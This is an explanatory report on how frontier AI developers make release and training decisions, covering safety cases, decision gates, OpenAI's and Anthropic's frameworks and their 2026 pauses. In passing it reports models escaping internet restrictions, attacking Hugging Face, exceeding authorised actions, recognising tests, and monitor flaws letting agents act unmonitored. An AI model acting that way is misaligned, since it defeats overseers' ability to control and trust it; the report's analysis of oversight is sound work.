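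Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case should have identified the danger of fuel close to a very hot pipe. The people who prepared it treated the work as paperwork because they already assumed what they were supposed to test, that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after Nimrods had flown for 30 years. QinetiQ did not properly check BAE's work, so the Ministry gained little from its nominally independent adviser. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", which would at least remove the assumption of safety from the title.

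### Where the comparison breaks down

Thiokol's engineers knew which part might fail and why, but their warning did not reach senior decision-makers. An AI developer may have no such engineer. If no tester has thought of the way Heron will fail, even a perfect reporting system will carry no warning of it to the board.

NASA and the Ministry of Defence bought their equipment from contractors and put their own crews in it, so they had a strong reason to want the truth about it. A frontier developer builds, assesses and sells its own model, and much of the harm would fall on strangers, which makes self-assessment a bigger problem in AI. But developers replace their models every few months, so their staff have less excuse than the Nimrod team for relying on a long record.

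The two accidents show that self-assessment and summaries for boards can hide a fatal flaw, but not how often they do. Both are famous because they ended in disaster, and plenty of organisations do the same without ever having a catastrophe.

### Who can overrule a safety report?

OpenAI staff compile test results into one report and planned safeguards into another, and send both to the Safety Advisory Group. Leaders can also decide without the group, and a board committee can reverse their decision. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions the group reviews.

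Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, similar reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decision and shared it with the board and a separate trust. Since the 2026 rewrite, the board and the trust can also block large advances. At both companies, then, people who answer to the chief executive prepare most of what the board sees.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI had 33, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54. These are some of the scores for governance:

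| What the framework provides | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A clear process for go or no-go decisions | 75% | 75% |
| A committee that advises management on risk | 90% | 10% |
| People whose role is to challenge management | 50% | 25% |
| An executive in charge of risk | 0% | 75% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 90% | 25% |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 25% | 90% |
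| A promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings | 0% | 0% |

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for their go or no-go process, while seven scored 10 per cent or less for challenging management. Most had thought carefully about how to decide, but much less about how anyone could dispute the decision.

The scores measure what companies promise in one document, so a company with good practices but a short framework would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also say they did not judge whether the promised processes were any good. They scored Anthropic's policy before its 2026 rewrite, and their employer, SaferAI, had helped write the framework that came third.

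### OpenAI's changing safety leadership

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to track catastrophic risks. It reassigned the team's first head in July 2024, and his successor stepped down in spring 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The company then spread the team's work across several other teams and put governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders rotate every year. OpenAI said that this balanced continuity with fresh perspectives. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so "siloed" that they could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

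In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the company placed its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that release cycles had "come down greatly" and that coordinating safety was harder than ever. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team that month, but OpenAI disputes this, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that the company still had a head of preparedness, hired earlier in the year.

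Chen said the change would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. It may well, because people who work beside the researchers hear about problems sooner. But the safety staff's manager is now also responsible for the research they may need to stop. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra two months later suggests that OpenAI can still reject a model under the new structure.

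Staff are also less likely to share doubts if they fear the consequences. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company had cited how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that the three had violated policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI also claimed to have found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' public letter described, but gave no details. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who know only what the public knows may say less to outside reviewers.

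### What staff told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* quotes the Axios report as saying employees felt executives had "become out of touch with the severity of safety risks".

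Axios cited more than two dozen unnamed sources. Nobody outside Axios can check how senior they were or how many of their colleagues agreed, and worried people are more likely to call a reporter. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that executives had not responded to the specific charge that they would put profits first.

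If executives really are out of touch, doubts are being lost before they reach them, as happened at NASA. But Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, says in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Executives who do that have heard the doubts and are toning them down, which is closer to strategic misrepresentation. Both accounts could be true of different people. An executive could also fear AI in general and still be sincerely confident in the safety report for one model.

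### Does this excuse the people involved?

An institutional explanation for an overconfident report can obscure the responsibility of individuals. Haddon-Cave blamed a poor safety culture, but he also criticised ten people by name. He found that BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and that it deliberately did not tell its customer the scale of this at handover. An investigator who considered only culture would have missed that BAE withheld this information.

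Executives also choose the design, including whether safety staff report to the head of research and whether the form has room for a probability. An executive who inherits a bad process may be blameless, but keeping it after reading a review like METR's is a choice. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, raises the same question of executive responsibility. The state alleges an "internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but no court has tested the claim yet.

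Blaming individuals can leave the organisational causes in place, though. After Challenger, several of the managers involved left or moved to other jobs. In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia to damage from falling foam, a problem it had seen on earlier flights and come to accept. The board that investigated found many of the same organisational causes as in the Challenger accident.

### What this explanation predicts

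If institutional design causes the overconfidence, replacing the people should change little, and an independent reviewer should reach a less certain conclusion from the same evidence. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report fits the second prediction, since METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating based on the published evidence alone. OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra are a weaker example because the outside reviewer did not judge the same evidence. OpenAI called Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. The UK's AI Security Institute later ran its own tests and found that Astra strayed from intended behaviour more often than its predecessors, as Axadle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* reports.

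A better test may come from the four outside organisations named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months inside the company and assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions. Anyone could then compare Apollo's confidence in each claim with OpenAI's.

The comparison will be fair only if Apollo sees what OpenAI sees. OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complains that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told the broadcaster that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that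 assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

The public can also get less detail about outside reviewers' doubts than the developer does. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks last summer examining OpenAI's monitoring system. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

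If institutional design makes reports sound settled, investigators who read a developer's internal documents should find doubts in the testers' notes, fewer in the summary for executives and hardly any in the board's papers, but no message asking anyone to remove them. The doubts should also come back when the company changes the form. If Heron's developer replaced the two boxes with a space for a probability, the same testers with the same three weeks would write "15 per cent".

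## How does a decision gate turn uncertainty into a yes or no?

When the evidence at a decision gate could support either a yes or a no, the answer depends on the gate's default, the outcome that applies if nobody can settle the question.

A gate has five parts. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, they look like this:

| Part | What OpenAI's framework provides |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold not covered by an existing safeguards report |
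| Required evidence | A report on the model's capabilities and, if it reaches a threshold, a report on safeguards |
| Default if the evidence is unclear | Strict for safeguards, but left to judgment for capabilities |
| Decider | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Options between yes and no | More research, more testing of safeguards, stronger safeguards, or different conditions of release |

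Other developers' policies share some of these parts. According to METR, their common elements include set times for testing, conditions for halting development, and internal and external oversight.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", that lead to different gates. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at Critical could open unprecedented routes to such harm. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many of the world's best-defended systems without human help.

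The Safety Advisory Group first decides whether a model has reached a threshold. It starts with automated tests, for which OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. If the model scores below them, the group may conclude that it has not reached the High threshold and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.

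If a model is rated High, the group then considers its safeguards. It can recommend release once it is "confident" that they sufficiently minimise the risk. Otherwise it can ask for more tests, propose stronger safeguards, or suggest a more limited release. Doubt about safeguards therefore counts against release. But if weak tests wrongly put Heron below High, the group may never apply this stricter standard.

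Under the strictest default, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI sets that standard itself, so it also controls when the halt ends. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November, it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

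### From research to release

OpenAI's November 2026 account adds gates between research, internal use and release. At each gate, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access.

The same model could pass one of these reviews and fail the next. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that once staff start using the model, they can connect it to the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI relies heavily on isolation during research, but isolation protects much less once the model has these connections, so the company then depends more on the model's behaviour, limits built into the surrounding system, and monitoring as the model works. Even if Heron could not escape a sealed environment, reviewers would still know little about how it behaves with access to the company's code.

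OpenAI also has an automated gate for research, called Control Room, which it announced in November. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job that uses agents must have an approved safety case. Each job also has an identifier, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before producing any output. If a researcher or monitoring system orders a stop, the job stops receiving output from the model within 35 seconds. Control Room can confirm that someone approved the safety case but not that its argument is sound, so the people reviewing the case must still make that difficult judgment.

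If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests, a default engineers call "fail-closed". The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI applied this to frontier research first and planned to extend it to other research within days.

Before OpenAI announced Control Room, its stated default was already to pause when in doubt. In August, it expected its teams to pause an activity after an alert about a critical security boundary unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 20 September, a model in training got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. A monitor triggered an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically as expected.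 NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as admitting that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later, and OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models for 11 days.

A default therefore works only if the people on duty know it and the equipment can carry it out. Control Room addresses the equipment. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge whether monitors and staff stop jobs too readily or too rarely.

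### Where to draw the line

The simplest rule for a gate compares the expected harm with the benefit. Let B be the benefit of proceeding now, p the probability that proceeding causes the harm, and L the cost of that harm. On average, a developer that proceeds gains B and loses p times L. If it stops, it gains and loses nothing. It should therefore proceed if

p × L < B, or equivalently, p < B / L.

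Suppose releasing Heron now is worth $100 million, and the harm to avoid is a cyberattack that would do $10 billion of damage. The rule then favours release if the chance of the attack is below 1 per cent. Heron's testers think there is a 15 per cent chance that the model is over the company's capability threshold. If it is, they put the chance of the attack at 5 per cent, and if it is not, at 0.2 per cent. The overall chance is 0.15 × 5 per cent plus 0.85 × 0.2 per cent, or 0.92 per cent. The expected harm is $92 million, so the rule narrowly favours release.

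If the testers had said 20 per cent instead of 15, the expected harm would have been $116 million and the rule would have favoured holding Heron back. The answer changes at about 17 per cent, but the testers can't estimate the chance that precisely. If asked for a range, they might say 5 to 40 per cent.

Because the range is so wide, the default decides whether Heron is released. It is released if the testers must show that it is over the line, and held back if they must show that it is under. If the right figure was 5 per cent, holding Heron back gives up a net $56 million on average, while if it was 40 per cent, releasing Heron loses a net $112 million. With these numbers, holding is the cheaper mistake, and a larger possible harm would strengthen the case for making it the default.

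The rule also depends on whose losses the developer counts. If Heron's developer expected to bear only a tenth of the damage, its own line would be at 10 per cent instead of 1. It would then release Heron even if it were certain the model was over the threshold. This is one reason to have regulators and rules that a company cannot rewrite alone.

OpenAI's framework requires a judgment that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk instead of this calculation, and it gives no figure for either the risk or the benefit. Many people would defend leaving out the benefit when the harm could be thousands of deaths, since no amount of revenue obviously compensates for them. But the decision still requires a limit on acceptable risk, and "sufficiently" leaves the decider to set it. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards.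 It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

### When to wait for more evidence

Waiting is worthwhile if the new evidence could change the decision and the expected improvement is worth more than the delay costs. At the testers' original estimate of 15 per cent, the rule favours release. Suppose a longer test could show for certain whether Heron is over the threshold. If it is, the developer would hold it back and avoid a net loss of $400 million ($500 million of expected harm minus the $100 million benefit). There is a 15 per cent chance of that, so the test is worth $60 million. If the delay and the test together cost $40 million, the developer should wait.

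A weaker test might catch only half of the models over the threshold. Even with no false alarms, it would be worth only $30 million, and the developer should not wait for it. A test that Heron would pass whether or not it was dangerous would be worth nothing, however quick or cheap.

The value of a test also depends on how sure the testers already are. If they were 99 per cent sure that Heron was below the threshold, even the perfect test would be worth only $4 million. Evidence is worth most when the decision is close, which is also when a yes-or-no answer leaves out the most uncertainty.

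A limited release can be better than waiting or releasing in full. If Heron's developer gives 1 per cent of its customers access, it learns how people use the model while exposing far fewer of them to ordinary failures. This works less well for dangers that do not grow with the number of users, because a single stolen copy or escape could cause the whole loss. The developer also needs to be able to reverse the release, which it can do if the model runs only on its own servers but not if people have already downloaded the weights.

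### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose instead that Heron might delete a customer's files without permission. Testers give it 3,000 tasks, and it never does. As with the hacking task, they can put the true failure rate below about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1 per cent, because at any higher rate, 3,000 tasks would pass without a deletion less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this limit the 95 per cent upper bound.

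If customers then use Heron 10 million times, a rate of 0.1 per cent would cause 10,000 failures. The true number might be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show that. The testers would need 30 million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one expected failure in 10 million uses.

Whether 10,000 failures should stop a release depends on what each one costs. If each failure deletes a file that the customer can restore from a backup for $100, the total is $1 million. If each failure destroys $1 million of data, the total is $10 billion. A clean test record doesn't show this cost, so a board cannot decide from the record alone.

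Even the bound of 0.1 per cent depends on several assumptions:

- The trials are independent. If the testers ran 30 tasks 100 times each, and Heron always did the same thing on the same task, they really had 30 trials. The bound would then be almost 10 per cent.
- The testers notice every failure. If they miss half of them, the bound doubles to 0.2 per cent.
- The model, its tools and its safeguards stay the same after testing.
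- Use resembles testing, both in the tasks people set and in how the model behaves.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend. Suppose 1 per cent of real tasks run for days, Heron fails on 5 per cent of those, and the tests included none of them. These tasks alone would produce 5,000 failures, which no number of short tests would have predicted. OpenAI's existing tests similarly missed the failures of its long-running model. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that staff had used the model on extended, open-ended work, including mathematics that OpenAI said led to the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The model's persistence made it useful for such work but also gave it more chances to do things that users had not asked for.

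The assumption is weakened further when models recognize that they are being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. If Heron deletes files only when it believes nobody is testing it, 3,000 clean test results can't bound how often it will delete them in use.

### How gates change what developers report

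A gate can make reports more honest. If a developer decides in advance that a score of 60 per cent on a hacking test counts as a warning, it cannot easily explain away 70 per cent afterwards.

Naming the decider also helps, because testers then know whom to warn and investigators can ask that person what they were told. OpenAI says it documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Its staff can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. The safeguards report must also assess the remaining risk and mention any notable limitations of its evidence.

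But the same line gives a developer a reason to seek a score on the permitted side. Suppose Heron scores 61 per cent on one reasonable version of the hacking test and 58 on another, and the lower score would avoid months of work on safeguards. The developer can get the lower score without falsifying anything, simply by choosing the test, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. If outsiders could see many such results, they could check whether an unusual number of models scored just below the line. But each company releases only a few models a year, so this check would take a long time. It is more useful for the developer to commit to one version of the test in advance.

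When a yes replaces the testers' probability, losing that probability can affect later models too. Under OpenAI's framework, smaller or adapted versions of a model below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their abilities have increased significantly. Suppose Heron's developer has the same rule and makes five specialised versions of Heron. All five would inherit the original 15 per cent doubt, although their files might record only that Heron had passed. The developer could keep the doubt visible by recording the probability, its date and the reasons for it next to the decision, and requiring anyone who relies on the decision to read them.

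### Do the deciders understand the safety case?

A record of every doubt doesn't help a decider who does not understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that deciders should have to show that they understand it. A good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett, who also led the seven-component study, and his co-authors argue that this evidence is becoming less reliable because companies work under time pressure and AI can now write documents that seem coherent even if no person understands them.

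Under their proposal, the decider writes a Personal Understanding Statement that covers the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be considering. The last part matters because an executive could fully understand the case for releasing Heron to everyone without asking whether to release it only to a few security companies.

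For each of the four, the decider should be able to do five things. Applied to the argument that Heron is safe, the questions might be:

| Ability | A question for Heron's chief executive |
|---|---|
| Reason | Why does failing 300 hacking attempts support the claim that Heron is below the threshold? |
| Explain | Can you put the whole argument in your own words, without notes from an AI? |
| Predict | What happens to the argument if attackers have better tools than the testers? |
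| Challenge | What is the most plausible way in which it could be wrong? |
| Revise | What would have to change in the argument if we also released the weights? |

The decider also keeps a list of what they do not understand and answers two questions about each item: "Do I grasp this?" and "Does my decision depend on grasping it?" An executive who needs only a test's result, for example, does not have to understand how its scoring software works. If the decision depends on something the executive does not understand, they must learn it, explain why it is reasonable to trust someone else's understanding, or decline to decide. Barrett and colleagues also want deciders to investigate any sense of unease, using prompts such as "Are awkward facts being excluded?"

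The proposal includes deliberately uncomfortable tests, such as having the decider defend the case without automated help or respond to a plausible AI-written argument that contains a logical error.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two cases. The first was a fictional robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people. The second was the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they chose because both the uncertainty and the stakes are extreme. They found that justifying the understanding also changed the system, the safety argument and the decision. They devised the tests for deciders but did not check whether the tests were practical or measured understanding.

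The method might have helped with Anthropic's hacking tests, which the company wrongly believed were cut off from the internet. An executive completing the list would probably have admitted to not knowing how the isolation worked. Because the decision depended on that isolation, the executive would then have had to write down why it was reasonable to trust the contractor that provided the test environments. "They told us so" would have looked weak in writing and might have prompted someone to check the connection. But the executive could also have written "our contractor specialises in this" and moved on. Trusting others is the easiest way to pass without learning anything, but the method has to allow it because nobody can personally understand every part of a long safety case.

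The method would do less to change motives. An executive who fully understood the 15 per cent might still release Heron because most of the damage would fall on other people. Executives could also be coached for the questions, especially if the staff who wrote the safety case also marked the answers. The written list might still help an investigator see afterwards which doubts the executive knew about and chose to accept.

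To test whether the method improves decisions, researchers could give experienced reviewers a set of safety cases, some sound and some with a serious hidden flaw, and ask half the reviewers, chosen at random, to complete the statement before deciding. If 30 per cent of reviewers normally spotted a given flaw and the method raised this to 60 per cent, a study with about 40 reviewers in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The sound cases are needed because, if the method only made reviewers more suspicious, they would catch more flaws but also reject more safe systems.

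## Have decision gates changed what developers do?

Developers held back models and stopped training several times in 2026, at some disadvantage to themselves by their own account. In most of these cases, managers chose to do so although no written gate clearly required it. The clearest effect of a gate was on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's rule for models at the "Critical" level slowed work on Astra and probably influenced the terms of its release, but did not prevent the release.

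### Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities, and gave access first to companies that could fix the software flaws the model found.

No capability threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), covered this danger. The company had published version 3.0 of the policy two months earlier. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (an assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI that gives their own views) that this version removed all references to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed only as an ability under assessment. Anthropic's managers therefore acted at their own discretion.

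Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He said it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter critical of the company. Outsiders cannot check that estimate, but they can see that Anthropic published a full system card for a model most people could not use.

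### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires it to halt development of a model at the Critical level. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level for cyberattacks. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected organisations two days later, publishing a system card with the release. Only a small group of testers would have access to its full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

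The rule seems to have made a difference, because OpenAI acted while still in doubt and delayed research it wanted to do. But the framework doesn't say how much doubt should trigger a halt or which controls are adequate, so managers had to decide both. They went from the first warning to a limited release in 27 days, while the company was rewriting the framework. Outsiders can't tell whether the gate could have stopped the release.

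### The training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August after its models attacked Hugging Face. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and did not quantify the cost.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a training run reached an outside chatbot and continued despite an alert. The company's rule for serious alerts covered only the activity that set off the alert, but managers used their discretion to halt training of all its most capable models for 11 days, to make up for a gate that had not worked.

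OpenAI (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, said this pause came "at a real competitive cost", but again gave no figure. The company publicised the start of the pause better than its end. After that post appeared on 30 November, TechCrunch asked OpenAI whether the pause was still on, according to the Greek site InfoCom.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the clearest decision against release in the record, because OpenAI gave up a planned release on the basis of its own tests. The framework's standard for safeguards applied, but it includes no figure, so someone still had to judge that the model's lapses were too serious.

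OpenAI probably lost less from the decision than it might seem, because by November it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. The decision also left little public evidence. Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so when a gate leads them to cancel a release, outsiders may never see the test results behind the decision. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview is a useful exception.

Anthropic's training delay was voluntary too. In November, Amodei said the company had moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security or safety had not improved enough by January (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026).

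The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts. It accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines. Funds that track a share index had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may not mean that investors saw little cost in the delay.

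### How Anthropic loosened its own gate

From 2023, Anthropic said it would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the RSP, published on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. It argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it might then have to adopt very burdensome safeguards or pause. By the company's own account, then, a strict gate could make its reports less honest.

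The threshold for automated AI research shows how this could happen. Under Anthropic's old policy, a model reached the threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In early February, it said it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that its models had reached this point. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, and dropped the promise of a written explanation. A company trying to avoid its own gate might do the same, but so might one that sincerely thought it had set the threshold in the wrong place, and Anthropic had at least told readers how close the decision was.

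Anthropic replaced the old promises by dividing its safeguards into two groups. It promised to keep some whatever its competitors did, including the ASL-3 protections that it first used for Claude Opus 4. It turned others into recommendations for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model's weights. It also introduced regular risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a public list of safety goals that it described as "no hard commitments". If a competitor adopts a more effective safeguard, Anthropic will try to match it, provided the cost is comparable.

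Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it publicly. He said he had always seen the first policy as an initial version and expected it to change a great deal. He saw such policies as a way to build agreement that could lead to regulation, and had written earlier that they could include escape clauses. Political support for slowing AI down had since fallen well short of his hopes. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and said the company was responsible for that impression.

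People who had relied on the commitment were not satisfied. One critic said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus, so that it could not change course later. The critic argued that if Anthropic could release itself whenever it wished, it had never made a commitment. Another said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. Others complained that Anthropic treated the lack of political will as outside its control, when it could have told the public that a pause was possible and desirable.

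Williams and Freund at first viewed the change negatively, then became more positive. They thought that if Anthropic could not meet its own requirements, it could pause and fall behind, use its escape clause and argue that its model added little to the overall risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought it was more honest than leaving a promise in place that the company would not follow. They still worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that other companies would use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic still largely evaluated its own work.

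Their argument is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause. But part of a public promise's value is that breaking it is embarrassing, and Anthropic gave up that deterrent before the promise had forced it to pause. Even without the old promise, though, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and later delayed training, so its managers were still willing to stop when they saw a reason to, although outsiders have less to hold them to if they decide not to.

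Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and in May it redefined the threshold for novel weapons. The measures Amodei announced in November go further than that, but they are voluntary steps that he hopes "to formalize over time".

### When a rival doesn't wait

Both companies have allowed for the possibility that a rival will be less careful:

| Policy | When the company may use weaker safeguards | Conditions |
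|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version (2023) | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe | AI must itself be helpful in defending against that rival |
| Anthropic, second version (2024) | When a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic must invest heavily in making the case for US government action |
| OpenAI (2025) | When a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards | OpenAI must confirm this, announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
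| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | By default, unless rivals adopt stronger safeguards or Anthropic has a clear lead | It must keep its existing protections and publish risk reports |

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's second version because it applies only after a rival has released its system. It also leaves the strict rule in place until OpenAI announces an exception, whereas Anthropic's new policy starts from the lower standard. But for most of the clause's conditions, OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

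Competition can weaken a gate even if the developer cares about everyone its model might harm. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that testers put the chance that Heron is over the threshold at 20 per cent, and that releasing it would bring $100 million in benefits and $116 million in expected harm. The developer should hold it back.

If a rival released an equally dangerous model, Heron would bring in only $60 million, because the two companies would share customers. It would also add only $46 million in expected harm, because many attackers could already use the rival's model. Releasing Heron would then come out $14 million ahead. If the rival does the same calculation, each company will hold back or release according to which it is sure the other will do. If both release, they gain $120 million between them and cause $162 million in expected harm, so they would have done better to wait.

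With these numbers, the developer should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 47 per cent chance that the rival will too, so it needs some way to see what the rival is doing. OpenAI complained in November that it increasingly has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. The calculation is also easy to abuse, because the developer estimates how much extra harm Heron would cause. If the true figure were $70 million instead of $46 million, releasing Heron would be a mistake even after the rival had gone ahead.

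### Limits based on perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits and commit not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which falls as predictions improve.

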